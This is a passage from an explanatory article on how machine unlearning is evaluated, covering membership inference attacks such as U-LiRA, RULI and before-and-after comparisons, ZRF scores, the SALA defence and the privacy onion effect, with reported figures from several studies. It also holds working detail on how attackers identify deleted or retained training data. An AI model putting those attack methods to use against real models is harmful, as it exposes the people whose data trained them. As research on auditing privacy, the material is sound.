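With the random strings, by contrast, the attack's accuracy fell sharply by the second pass of further training on the rest of the data, as the losses of models that had unlearned the strings came to overlap with those of models that had never seen them. The unlearned models' losses then kept rising, and by the tenth pass the attack was as successful as before unlearning, but now because the models assigned the strings unusually low probabilities. Stopping after two passes would have worked well for the strings but badly for the private information, which the models forgot much more slowly.

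Hayes and colleagues tried to prevent this by skipping any string once the model assigned it a lower probability than models not trained on it did on average. They stopped unlearning when more than half of the strings were being skipped. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. Many of the skipped strings kept becoming less likely, probably because the model was learning to give every random string a high loss.

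The PaLM 2 figures are hard to compare with those for images because the never-seen models were prepared differently. In the CIFAR-10 experiment they had also gone through unlearning, but with other photographs, whereas in the PaLM 2 experiment they had not gone through any. The attack on PaLM 2 could therefore succeed by detecting a general side effect of unlearning, even if the model held no trace of a particular salary. High accuracy still shows that the unlearned models differ from retrained ones, but it does not necessarily show that an outsider with only the unlearned model could tell which texts it had unlearned.

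### RULI separates leakage from closeness to retraining

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, measure these two properties separately. Their framework, RULI, has a test for each:

- The leakage test compares models that unlearned a photograph with models that never trained on it but unlearned other photographs.
- The closeness test compares models that unlearned the photograph with models retrained without it, which have not gone through unlearning at all.

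Suppose an unlearning method makes the company's model less confident about everything. After unlearning, the rescaled confidence on a certain photograph averages 1, whether or not the photograph was deleted, but in retrained models it averages 3. If the variances are 1, the leakage test does no better than guessing, while the closeness test is right 84% of the time. Only the leakage test is a realistic attack, because an outsider can query one unlearned model and no retrained models.

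#### Attacking the most vulnerable photographs

RULI also changes which images the evaluator tests. Carlini and colleagues found that unusual training examples, such as images with wrong labels, are much easier to detect than typical ones. A random forget set consists mostly of typical images, so average results can look reassuring even if a few people are badly exposed. Naderloui and colleagues used LiRA to find CIFAR-10 images that the original model had memorised strongly ("vulnerable") and others it had hardly memorised ("protected"). They trained 90 shadow models and ran the leakage test first on random images, then on vulnerable images deleted together with protected ones. Each cell in the table gives the attack's accuracy, followed by its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. GA+ raises the loss on the forget set and then trains on the retain set.

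| Unlearning method | Random images | Vulnerable images in a mixed forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 48.0%, 1.0% | 53.4%, 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 51.8%, 3.0% | 68.3%, 8.5% |
| GA+ | 54.8%, 7.0% | 68.5%, 22.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 52.8%, 4.0% | 72.4%, 18.5% |

The attack on SCRUB was right about two times in three on the vulnerable images, but an evaluator who tested random images would conclude that SCRUB leaks almost nothing.

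When the forget set contained only vulnerable images, the attack on SCRUB was right just 54.5% of the time. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging causes the worse result in the mixed set. Most methods update the model on small batches, and a batch in which many images need little change may not move the model enough to unlearn the few that need a lot. They have not tested this explanation. If it is right, unlearning could also be less effective for real deletion requests, which would usually mix both kinds.

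Most of RULI's improvement over U-LiRA comes from choosing vulnerable targets. Naderloui and colleagues ran both attacks on both kinds of target after unlearning with SCRUB. The table gives the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | Random images from one class | Vulnerable images in a mixed forget set |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| RULI | 1.7% | 11.8% |

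On the one-class images, their version of U-LiRA was 53.8% accurate against SCRUB and 50.2% accurate against the sparsity method. Both figures are much lower than Hayes and colleagues' results would suggest for nearly the same task. The networks may explain part of the difference, since attacks are usually less accurate against networks that generalise better. Hayes and colleagues trained without data augmentation (flipped and shifted copies of the images) and reached 73% test accuracy, while the shadow models for RULI reached at least 88%.

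#### A method can leak little and still be far from retraining

The sparsity method did best on leakage and worst on closeness. On the vulnerable images, RULI's leakage test was right 54.4% of the time for the sparsity method and 65.5% for SCRUB. Its closeness test was right 81.1% of the time for the sparsity method and 67.4% for SCRUB.

Unlearning also made the model less accurate on unusual retained images. A retrained model classified 96.2% of the retained vulnerable images correctly, compared with 70.1% after SCRUB and 45.1% after the sparsity method. Accuracy on the whole retain set was still 97.6% after SCRUB and 94.8% after the sparsity method. The sparsity method makes the model worse at memorising in general, which may protect deleted images but reduce accuracy on unusual retained ones. An evaluator who measured only leakage would miss this loss of accuracy and judge the method successful.

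RULI also works on small language models. After gradient-based unlearning of seven-token sequences from Wikipedia articles, the leakage test found up to 54% of the deleted sequences at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Comparing the model before and after unlearning

The attacks above all use one model. Some attackers have access to two, because they queried the company's classifier before the deletion and can query it again afterwards. Min Chen and co-authors first showed in 2021 that access to both models reveals which examples were deleted. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack to classify examples as deleted, retained or never trained on.

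A simplified example shows why an attacker can learn more from two models than from one. Suppose the company's classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on photographs it was trained on and 0.60 on others, and the company deletes one photograph and retrains the classifier from scratch without it.

| Photograph | Before | After | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
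| Retained | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Never trained on | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.20 |

An attacker who has only the unlearned model can't tell a deleted photograph from one that was never in the training data. If the attacker also has the original model, the difference between the two models' outputs identifies the deleted photograph, and the sum separates a photograph that was kept in the training data from one that was never in it. Fu and colleagues use shadow models to train a classifier on differences and sums of this kind.

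In one test, they attacked a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The unlearning method was Bourtoule and colleagues' scheme, which splits the data and retrains only the affected parts. The attack put 95.6% of the photographs in the right group. Because the scheme is exact, the deleted photographs had no influence on the new model. The attack succeeded because the old model still revealed them. Even a perfect deletion can therefore expose the person who asked for it if somebody kept the old model or its outputs, so a successful before-and-after attack is not evidence that an unlearning method failed to remove anything.

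Fu and colleagues also list U-LiRA and RULI as attacks that query both models. But in the U-LiRA and RULI papers, the attacker sees only the unlearned model, which makes the attacks' success more worrying for an unlearning method.

#### What deletion reveals about everyone else

Comparing the model before and after unlearning also exposes retained data. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, consider a user who requests a deletion in order to learn about other people's data. The user can justify querying the model before and after the deletion as a way to check that the company has complied.

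DVIA uses the change in a model's confidence after unlearning. Confidence usually changes very little on retained photographs, because the model has memorised them, and tends to shift more on photographs it never trained on. The attacker subtracts the old confidence from the new one to get Δ, then rescales it to ln((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)). A drop from 0.97 to 0.96 on a retained photograph gives −0.02, while a drop from 0.80 to 0.65 on an unseen one gives −0.30. The attacker then fits two bell curves and takes a ratio, as in LiRA, but uses the same two curves for every photograph. This makes DVIA a population attack that needs far fewer shadow models than LiRA.

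Fu and colleagues report that retained data can become easier to identify, even for an attacker without access to the old model. They ran an older population attack on a ResNet-18 before and after retraining it without the forget set. On CIFAR-10, the attack classified 80.3% of retained photographs as members before retraining and 90.9% after. On TinyImageNet, the share rose from 72.3% to 83.4%.

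These figures are weak evidence because they don't include the false-positive rates. If the attack also classified ten percentage points more of the unseen photographs as members, it would be no better at telling members from non-members. Hayes and colleagues' finding is stronger evidence, since U-LiRA compares the model's output on each retained photograph with the outputs of shadow models that never trained on it.

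Fu and colleagues also tested three defences against their attack: giving only the predicted class without probabilities, adding differential privacy, and using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. All three made the attack less successful but also lowered the model's accuracy. Dropout offered the best balance between the two.

### A method built to withstand these attacks

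A developer can train a model against attacks that compare each photograph with its own two distributions. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with SALA, an addition to existing unlearning methods. The developer first estimates the distributions of rescaled confidence that each training photograph would get from models trained with and without it. During unlearning, an extra penalty pulls each deleted photograph's confidence towards the distribution for models trained without it, and each retained photograph's confidence towards the distribution for models trained with it.

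The penalty is the squared distance from the target, in standard deviations. If never-trained models average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, an output of 4 gets a penalty of 4 and an output of −3 gets a penalty of 25. The penalty therefore pulls back outputs that the method has pushed too far, which the skipping rule in the PaLM 2 experiment couldn't do. Each photograph's target has a random offset, because outputs that all landed exactly on the mean would vary less than a retrained model's.

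Xiao and colleagues tested SALA and 12 other methods against two attackers after deleting random CIFAR-10 images. The unaware attacker ignores unlearning and compares "trained on" with "never trained on", as in LiRA. The aware attacker uses RULI. The table gives each attack's accuracy for some of the methods, so the target is 50%. (The paper calls the unaware attacker's accuracy "MIA efficacy", which here means that lower is better.)

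| Model | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| SALA, added to SalUn | 52.4% | 52.2% |
| SCRUB | 52.2% | 68.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 52.1% | 70.0% |
| RUM | 50.9% | 85.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 51.0% | 87.7% |
| SalUn | 51.9% | 92.4% |

The unaware attacker does little better than guessing against any of these models, so an evaluator using only that attack would see no reason to prefer one over another. Of the 12 older methods, RUM, gradient ascent and SalUn score best against the unaware attacker, but all three are among the four worst against the aware one. This is evidence against ranking methods with an attack that takes little compute, though the unaware attack here is per-example, unlike the simple attack that Hayes and colleagues used.

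A model unlearned with SalUn would also pass an accuracy check, since it classified 95.3% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 93.7% for the retrained model. Yet for a typical image, the outputs of models that had unlearned it with SalUn barely overlapped with those of retrained models.

The absolute figures depend heavily on how the researchers set up the attack and the unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues also used their attack, RULI, against SCRUB on random CIFAR-10 images, and it was right 51.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% here. Differences in training, tuning or threshold choice could all contribute to the gap, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

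SALA adjusts each photograph's rescaled confidence in the correct class, and both attacks use that same number. An attack that used the other nine class probabilities, or the model's inner layers, might do better. SALA's mathematical guarantee also covers only this number. If the developer knows the target distributions exactly, the guarantee limits how far the number's distribution for a photograph can be from that of retrained models. In the paper's example settings the limit is about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The measured gap was 0.14, but some of that is probably estimation error, because even retrained models had a measured gap of 0.06.

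### What these attacks require

#### Many shadow models

Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA improves with up to about 64 shadow models and gains little after that. With fewer models, estimating one variance for all photographs works better than estimating a separate one for each. They also describe a version that needs less computation because it trains only models without the photograph, then checks whether the target's confidence is unusually high. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it identified 7.1% of members, compared with 8.4% for the full attack. However, this version would miss over-forgotten photographs, because the target's confidence on them is unusually low.

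Attacks on unlearned models take more computation because the attacker also has to run the unlearning method on the shadow models. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that giving each of 1,200 target images 30 unlearned shadow models takes RULI as much computation as training 36 models, and U-LiRA as much as training about 270. The figure for RULI looks low, since their experiments trained 90 models.

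The company could feasibly train 64 shadow models for a small classifier. Retraining a CIFAR-10 network took Xiao and colleagues about 27 minutes, so training 64 shadow models would take about 29 hours on the same hardware. But retraining once would have solved the problem in 27 minutes. These attacks are therefore more useful for deciding whether to trust an unlearning method than for checking each deletion. SALA requires a similar amount of computation at the start, because its most accurate version estimates the target distributions from 64 shadow models. The developer can reuse these models for later requests, and a version that needs only one specially structured training run still held the aware attacker to 56%.

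*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that, for ordinary models, LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio of test loss to training loss, which can be calculated without shadow models. The ratio can serve as a warning sign, but it can't replace U-LiRA because it describes the model as a whole, not what happened to particular deleted photographs.

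#### A well-informed attacker

U-LiRA and RULI assume an attacker who knows as much as the adversary in the guessing game. Hayes and colleagues admit that this may be unrealistic in most settings, but defend the assumption by arguing that privacy is about the worst case and that evaluating with a weak attacker creates false confidence.

LiRA can still work when the attacker doesn't know exactly how the target was trained. It worked equally well when the shadow models' training data had no overlap with the target's. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 with shadow models of a different size, the true-positive rate fell only from 5% to 4%. Wrong guesses about data augmentation weakened the attack more, as did shadow data from a different source. Fu and colleagues report that their before-and-after attack still works when the attacker's shadow models use a different unlearning algorithm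 from the target's. Such a mismatch could matter a great deal for U-LiRA, because one algorithm may push the scores of deleted photographs below the never-seen level while another leaves them above it. An auditor inside the company has all the necessary information, so assuming that the attacker knows these details is a problem only for someone estimating the risk from outsiders.

#### Outputs that follow a bell curve

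U-LiRA can also fail because it fits bell curves to values that may not follow one. Suppose half of the models that unlearned a photograph give it a rescaled confidence very close to 0, and the other half very close to 4. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2. If never-seen models follow a true bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the two fitted curves are identical, and U-LiRA returns a probability of ½ for every output. An attacker who looked at the actual values would notice that values near 2 are common for never-seen models but almost absent for unlearned ones.

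Hayes and colleagues built a similar artificial case, in which U-LiRA was about 58% accurate. Replacing the bell curves with smoothed histograms (kernel density estimates) raised the accuracy to nearly 80%. On one real CIFAR-10 image from their experiments, the same change raised it from 50.1% to 55.6%. They point out that a developer could easily give almost any model two-peaked outputs without retraining it, so an unlearning method could score well on U-LiRA by distorting the model's outputs instead of removing data.

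RULI uses smoothed histograms partly for this reason, but bell curves let an attacker estimate how rare an extreme value is from relatively few shadow models. An attacker who relies only on the observed values can't set a false-positive rate below 1 divided by the number of models that never saw the example. With 128 such models, the lowest possible rate is about 0.8%, eight times the 0.1% at which Carlini and colleagues recommend judging an attack.

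## Where the two scores disagree

A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. The ZRF score depends on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the classes on deleted photographs, while membership inference depends on whether it responds to those photographs differently from ones it never trained on. A retrained model that confidently recognises cats, deleted or new, has a low ZRF score, but an attacker can't tell the deleted photographs from the new ones. A model that assigns a probability of 0.1 to every class on the deleted photographs, and behaves normally otherwise, has a ZRF score of 1, but an attacker can pick out the deleted photographs almost perfectly.

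This contrast holds for attacks that compare deleted photographs with new ones. But the share of the forget set that a simple attack classifies as members can correlate so closely with the ZRF score that the two measure almost the same thing.

### Rockets and babies

Chundawat and colleagues report both scores for the 20-class image task in which they deleted one sub-class at a time. These are their results for ResNet-18:

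| Deleted images | ZRF, original | ZRF, retrained | ZRF, unlearned | Attack, original | Attack, retrained | Attack, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Mushrooms | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Lamps | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Babies | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Sea | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

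The attack figure, which the paper calls a probability, is almost certainly the share of deleted images that the attack classifies as members. The first preprint gives the figure to three decimals, and every value is a multiple of 0.002, as expected for a share of the 500 training images in each sub-class. If so, the attack classified 491 of the 500 rocket images as members with the original model, 261 with the retrained model and one with the unlearned model.

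For the rockets, the unlearning method changed both scores more than retraining did. ZRF rose by 0.06 with retraining and by 0.12 with the unlearning method. The number of rockets the attack identified as members fell by 230 with retraining and by 490 with the unlearning method. Both scores overshot the retrained model's in all ten of the paper's experiments of this kind, five with ResNet-18 and five with a Vision Transformer. The two scores therefore agree with each other, but someone who only wants a high ZRF score and a low attack figure would count the overshoot as a success.

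Their agreement adds little, because this attack measures nearly the same thing as ZRF. The attack comes from *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020), and its classifier uses only the entropy of the model's output. Entropy rises as the probabilities become more even, and so does ZRF if the untrained network's output is close to uniform. Across the five sub-classes, the correlation between the retrained models' ZRF scores and their attack figures is −0.98 for ResNet-18 and −0.99 for the Vision Transformer. Five points is very few, but the definitions also suggest a strong negative correlation.

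The babies show what the attack responds to. The retrained model had never trained on a photograph of a baby, yet the attack classified 419 of the 500 as members, and all 419 are false alarms. The model had trained on boys, girls, men and women, which belong to the same broad class, and it put most of the babies there. The attack apparently mistook this confidence for membership. The retrained model hardly ever put rockets in the right class, and the attack still classified 52% of them as members, presumably because the model was confident about many of its wrong answers. (The 0.52 may look like a coin flip, but it is a share of images, not an accuracy, and its closeness to one half is a coincidence.)

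With the Vision Transformer and the sea images, removing the training data barely changed the attack's result. Retraining without the images lowered the share that the attack identified as training data from 1.00 to 0.968, or by 16 photographs out of 500. The incompetent-teacher method lowered it by 441 photographs, so most of that drop was not caused by the absence of the training data.

*Forgetting Outside the Box* says that an attack should ideally give the same result as it does on the retrained model. A higher value means that removal failed, and a lower one may produce the Streisand effect. In their first preprint, Chundawat and colleagues call it "an interesting observation" that their attack figures are lower than those for a model trained without the data, and they suggest that a different teacher could bring the figures closer. They don't link this result to the Streisand effect,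 although they warn about that effect elsewhere in the preprint. The version published in 2023 drops the remark from its discussion of these results and presents the fall from 0.982 to 0.002 on rockets simply as a low risk of attack.

The paper also measures the distance between the unlearned and retrained models directly, which ought to show how serious the overshoot is, but the two results contradict each other. For rockets, it reports an average JS divergence of 0.04 and an average "activation distance" (the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities) of 0.67. A distance of 0.67 means that the two models assign at least 0.47 of the total probability to different classes, which implies a JS divergence of at least ½ × 0.47² ≈ 0.11. At least one of the published figures must be wrong or come from a different run, so the low JS divergence can't be used to argue that the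 overshoot was harmless.

### Conflicts in published results

*A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification* (Safa, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) reports both scores for several methods, and the two scores conflict in some of its results. The table gives accuracy on the deleted images as a percentage of the original model's. A higher attack figure means the attack rated the deleted images as more likely to be members of the training set. UNSIR trains the model on noise designed to maximise its errors on a class, then repairs the model with retained data.

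| Deletion | Model | Accuracy on deleted images | ZRF | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5%, ResNet-18 | Original | 100 | 0.793 | 0.769 |
| Random 5%, ResNet-18 | Retrained | 99 | 0.796 | 0.748 |
| Random 5%, ResNet-18 | SCRUB | 104 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Rocket class, ResNet-18 | Original | 100 | 0.978 | 0.946 |
| Rocket class, ResNet-18 | Retrained | 0 | 0.996 | 0.014 |
| Rocket class, ResNet-18 | UNSIR | 44 | 0.987 | 0.058 |
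| Rocket class, Vision Transformer | Original | 100 | 0.986 | 0.785 |
| Rocket class, Vision Transformer | Retrained | 0 | 0.996 | 0.012 |
| Rocket class, Vision Transformer | SCRUB | 0 | 0.984 | 0.300 |

Under the usual reading, the two scores conflict most sharply for SCRUB on random deletion. Its ZRF score of 1.000 would mean complete forgetting, and its attack figure of 0.990 would mean almost none. The conflict disappears when they are compared with the retrained model's values of 0.796 and 0.748, because SCRUB is far from both. Both scores then indicate that SCRUB produced an abnormal model, and its loss of accuracy on the retain set confirms this.

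It is less clear why the attack figure is so high. SCRUB's outputs on the deleted images were almost uniform, and a simple attack would normally classify such images as unseen. But if the attack classifier was trained on the damaged model's outputs, it may have had almost no signal, and such a classifier can put nearly everything in one group. When Safa and colleagues deleted more of the data, up to 45%, SCRUB's attack figure fell from 0.99 to 0.69. Its ZRF score stayed above 0.997, so something about the attack changed a great deal while the outputs stayed about as even as before.

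With UNSIR, the membership inference score is the misleading one. At 0.058, it is close to the retrained model's 0.014, so an evaluator who relied on it would accept the result. But the model kept 44% of its original accuracy on rockets, whereas a retrained model has none. UNSIR's ZRF score of 0.987 reflects this better, because it is only halfway from the original model's score to the retrained model's. However, those two scores differ by only 0.017, and few readers would be alarmed by 0.987.

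The two scores agree on the Vision Transformer unlearned with SCRUB, though Safa and colleagues see a conflict there too, describing the result as "suggesting reliable forgetting but reduced security". SCRUB's ZRF score of 0.984 is slightly lower than the original model's, which means the outputs on rockets were further from random after unlearning than before. Accuracy on rockets was zero, so the model had probably become confident in wrong answers. The attack figure of 0.300 fits that explanation if the attack responds to confidence. The apparent conflict comes from treating any ZRF score near 1 as a success.

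Both scores can also move in the wrong direction together, even when a model has been retrained without the data. When Safa and colleagues retrained the Vision Transformer without a random 5% of CIFAR-10, the membership inference score rose from 0.802 to 0.852 and the ZRF score fell. Someone who looked only at the direction of these changes would wrongly conclude that removing the data had made the model remember it better.

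### Four constructed cases

Published results rarely show what happened to individual photographs, so the four cases below use invented numbers to show why the two scores disagree. Each case has ten classes, natural logarithms and a reference network that gives every class a probability of 0.1. Unless stated otherwise, a model splits the probability left over from its top class evenly among the other classes. The simple attack classifies a photograph as a member if the model's confidence in the correct class is above 0.85. The other attack is U-LiRA, and we assume that rescaled confidences follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

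- An easy photograph: a clear picture of a truck gets a confidence of 0.99 from every model, whether or not the model trained on it.
- An over-forgotten photograph: a retrained model would give a picture of a cat 0.9 for "cat", but the unlearned model gives every class 0.1.
- A confidently wrong answer: a retrained model would again give the cat 0.9, but the unlearned model gives 0.99 to "truck".
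- A half-and-half forget set: a retrained model would give 0.9 to the correct class on 500 of the company's deleted photographs and 0.6 on the other 500. The unlearning method leaves the first 500 untouched, at 0.999, and makes the outputs on the rest uniform.

| Case | ZRF, unlearned | ZRF, retrained | Simple attack: members, unlearned | Simple attack: members, retrained | U-LiRA accuracy (target 50%) |
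|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy photograph | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Over-forgotten photograph | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Confidently wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0% | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Half-and-half forget set | 0.74 | 0.74 | 50% | 50% | 95% |

For the easy photograph, U-LiRA's 50% is correct because the model's output carries no information about whether it trained on the photograph. The ZRF score is near its minimum and the simple attack classifies the photograph as a member, so both misleadingly suggest that nothing has been forgotten. Because the original model would give the same output, this photograph can't help an evaluator decide whether the method works.

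The over-forgotten photograph gets a perfect ZRF score, and the simple attack classifies it as one the model never saw. The two results agree, but both are misleading, much as they were with the rockets. U-LiRA is right again, because an output this flat is more than four standard deviations below what retrained models give. Comparison with the retrained model's ZRF score of 0.63 would also have revealed the problem.

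ZRF and the simple attack conflict on the confidently wrong answer. ZRF is low, which usually suggests that the model hasn't forgotten the photograph, while the attack classifies it as unseen because the confidence in "cat" is close to zero. The low ZRF correctly reflects an output more concentrated than a retrained model's. But ZRF doesn't depend on which class has the high probability, so it can't distinguish an unchanged model from one that has learned a wrong answer. An attack based on entropy would classify the photograph as a member, which would match the low ZRF, so whether the scores conflict depends on the choice of attack. The quickest way to tell the two models apart is to check which class the model predicted.

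U-LiRA also succeeds in the last case, as long as the method leaves the same photographs untouched in every run. The other two scores show nothing, even when compared with the retrained model's values.

### Averages that hide individual photographs

In the half-and-half case, the untouched photographs score 0.48 on ZRF and the uniform ones score 1.00, which averages to 0.74. The retrained model's photographs score 0.63 and 0.85, which also averages to 0.74. Yet the half-and-half model gives no photograph the right output. The owners of the 500 untouched photographs have had nothing removed, and an attacker can easily spot the 500 uniform ones as deleted. The simple attack also misses this because it only counts members. It finds 500 in each model, even though the half-and-half model's confidences are all wrong.

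Comparing the two models photograph by photograph reveals the difference, with an average JS divergence of 0.09 between their outputs. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel in this average because a divergence is never negative. They can cancel in ZRF, which measures each model's distance from a third network, because a model's output can be too close to that network's on one photograph and too far from it on another.

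Xiao and colleagues examine how often this matters for real methods. They use an existing summary score called Tug-of-War, which multiplies three factors, one each for accuracy on the test, retain and forget sets. Each factor is one minus the relative gap to the retrained model, so a perfect match gives 1. For example, if forget-set accuracy is 95.3% and the retrained model's is 93.7%, the factor is 0.98. They also introduce distribution non-overlap, which measures individual examples. For each example, they estimate how the rescaled confidence varies over many unlearning runs and over many retraining runs, then subtract the overlap of the two distributions from one, so 1 means no overlap. For the deleted photographs in the half-and-half case, this would average about 0.89.

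Researchers found that leading methods can come close to a perfect Tug-of-War score and still have a large average non-overlap. Methods with more non-overlap also leaked more about deleted examples under the RULI attack. These results make the half-and-half case less artificial than it looks, although real errors are unlikely to split so evenly.

Averaging over runs can mislead in the same way. Spartalis and colleagues tested random-label unlearning on a Vision Transformer trained on TinyImageNet, using three random seeds. The attack figure averaged 0.50 (standard deviation 0.43), accuracy on the deleted images averaged 0.61 (0.52), and retain-set accuracy averaged 0.64 (0.55). Two runs close to the retrained model (0.76, 0.90 and 0.96 on the three measures) and one run that ruined the model, scoring about zero on all three, would produce these deviations. If that is what happened, the averages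 don't describe any of the three models.

An average can even be a poor training target. Mirlach and colleagues move the model's outputs on a whole batch of deleted photographs towards one average, taken over its outputs on new photographs with the same mix of classes. If the batch contains equal numbers from ten classes and the model classifies most of the new photographs correctly, the average is roughly 0.1 for each class. This is nearly the uniform target that they wanted to avoid, and a model that reached it would have a ZRF score close to 1. Their membership inference results stay close to a retrained model's, so training presumably stops well short of the target. Averaging within each class would avoid the problem.

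### Settling a conflict

When the scores disagree, the most useful step is to calculate both for the original model and for a retrained one. A score that barely separates those two models, like the entropy attack on the sea images, deserves little weight. Otherwise, an evaluator should judge the unlearned model by how close its score is to the retrained model's, whether higher or lower. This resolves the published conflicts above and three of the four constructed cases. The half-and-half case also requires comparing outputs for individual photographs, preferably with several retrained models, because the output for a single photograph varies with the random seed.

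Recent papers have moved towards this way of reading results. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' forget-set accuracy as its main measure, and warns against "blindly" minimising forget-set accuracy. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also recommends judging unlearning against a retrained reference, comparing the models' internal representations as well as their outputs.

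All of this requires the retraining that ZRF was meant to avoid. How much that matters depends on how long the model takes to retrain. Spartalis and colleagues needed about five minutes to retrain a ResNet-18 on 90% of CIFAR-10, so a paper that uses this common benchmark saves almost no time by avoiding retraining, and it can use one retrained model as the reference for every method it compares. Retraining their Vision Transformer on TinyImageNet took nearly four hours, which is still manageable. They treated retraining on ImageNet as impractical, and in that case there may be no clean way to resolve a conflict between the two scores.

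An evaluator who can't retrain can still use the original model's ZRF score and attack figure on new photographs as rough targets, provided the deletions are scattered. Mirlach and colleagues assumed that the original model's average output on new photographs would be close to a retrained model's, and their experiment with random deletions supported this. This approach would not work for the rockets or the babies. The retrained models' attack figures for those groups were 0.52 and 0.84, and no one could have predicted such different targets from the original model's near-identical figures of 0.98 and 1.00.

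## Why a failed attack does not prove removal

Suppose the company runs a membership inference attack on its unlearned model, and the attack does no better than guessing on the 1,000 deleted photographs. The company concludes that the photographs no longer influence the model. That conclusion depends on three premises:

- The attack is close to the best one possible.
- The attack could detect the photographs before unlearning.
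- Membership is the only trace that matters.

### Attacks can refute a claim but not confirm it

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) treats an audit as a hypothesis test that can falsify a claim of unlearning. Under the retraining criterion with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for example, a rule that flags 5% of retrained models may flag at most about 5.5% of unlearned ones. If the same rule flags 10% of unlearned models, the claim is refuted, provided the auditor has tested enough models to rule out chance.

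A rule that flags only 5.2% does not refute the claim, but the criterion must hold for every possible rule, and no auditor can try them all. Only a mathematical proof about the unlearning method can cover attacks not yet invented. Without a proof, the auditor needs some reason to think the attack is strong, because simple attacks often miss what stronger ones find. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, use the term "illusory forgetting" for the mistake of treating a weak attack's failure as evidence that the data is gone.

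### Data that the attack never detected

If an attack missed a photograph in the original model, missing it again after unlearning is no evidence of removal. Under strict limits on false alarms, attacks miss most photographs in the original model. An attack that finds 1.5% of members would find about 15 of the company's 1,000 photographs before unlearning. If it finds none afterwards, the company has direct evidence about only those 15.

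A photograph that an attack misses today may also become detectable later, once other examples are removed. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that removing the most exposed training examples makes others easier to detect.

They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used LiRA to measure how easily an attacker could tell whether each image was in the training data. They then removed the 5,000 most vulnerable images, trained new networks on random halves of the other 45,000, and repeated the attack. The table gives the share of members the attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

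| Images under attack | Members found |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less vulnerable images, before the removal | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after the removal and retraining | 0.6% |

If the remaining images had stayed as safe as before, the rate would have been 0.1%. A network trained on half of the 45,000 images has about 22,500 members, so the attack would find about 135 of them instead of about 23.

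Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least vulnerable, left the attack's success almost unchanged, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. Measurement noise was negligible, since vulnerability scores from two separate sets of 100,000 networks had a correlation of 0.9998. The effect remained when they removed duplicate images and when they replaced the 5,000 vulnerable images with 5,000 randomly labelled ones from CIFAR-100. The last result suggests the networks were not simply using freed-up capacity to memorise other images.

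An image seems to become easier to detect when the few similar but more extreme images around it are removed, because it then becomes unusual itself. For ten images from the second layer, removing all 5,000 vulnerable images raised the attack's accuracy from 71% to 90%. Removing just 25 images chosen for their influence on each target raised it to about 82%.

Even for ten of the safest images, removing 25 chosen images for each raised the attack's accuracy from about 51% to 57% on average, and up to 61% for some. The increases were modest, so many of the images that are hard to detect now would probably stay that way.

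The effect matters if a company uses an attack to decide which deletion requests need action. Suppose the attack misses one owner's photograph, so the company tells her there is nothing to remove. Other owners then ask for deletion, and the company retrains without their photographs but with hers. The attack may now detect her photograph. Detecting it in the new model doesn't prove that the old model held a trace anyone could have used, but it does show that a failed attack doesn't justify keeping her photograph in the training data.

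Carlini and colleagues also point out that an attacker could request deletions chosen to expose a particular person. Similarly, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show theoretically in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for certain tasks that are secure when nobody deletes anything, imitating perfect retraining can put the remaining data at risk of reconstruction.

### Effects that outlast membership

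Training on a forget set can affect how a model classifies other images. For example, a few hundred mislabelled photographs might make a classifier confuse cats with dogs in general. After unlearning, the classifier might treat those photographs like new ones but still confuse cats with dogs. Membership inference would not detect this, because it only tests for differences between how the model treats deleted photographs and new ones.

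Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, designed the interclass confusion test to catch such effects. With the company's data, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator takes 500 cats and 500 dogs from the training data and swaps their labels.
2. The evaluator trains the original model on all 50,000 photographs, including the 1,000 with wrong labels.
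3. The evaluator applies the unlearning method, with those 1,000 as the forget set.
4. The evaluator counts how often the unlearned model confuses cats with dogs, both on the 1,000 photographs and on new ones.

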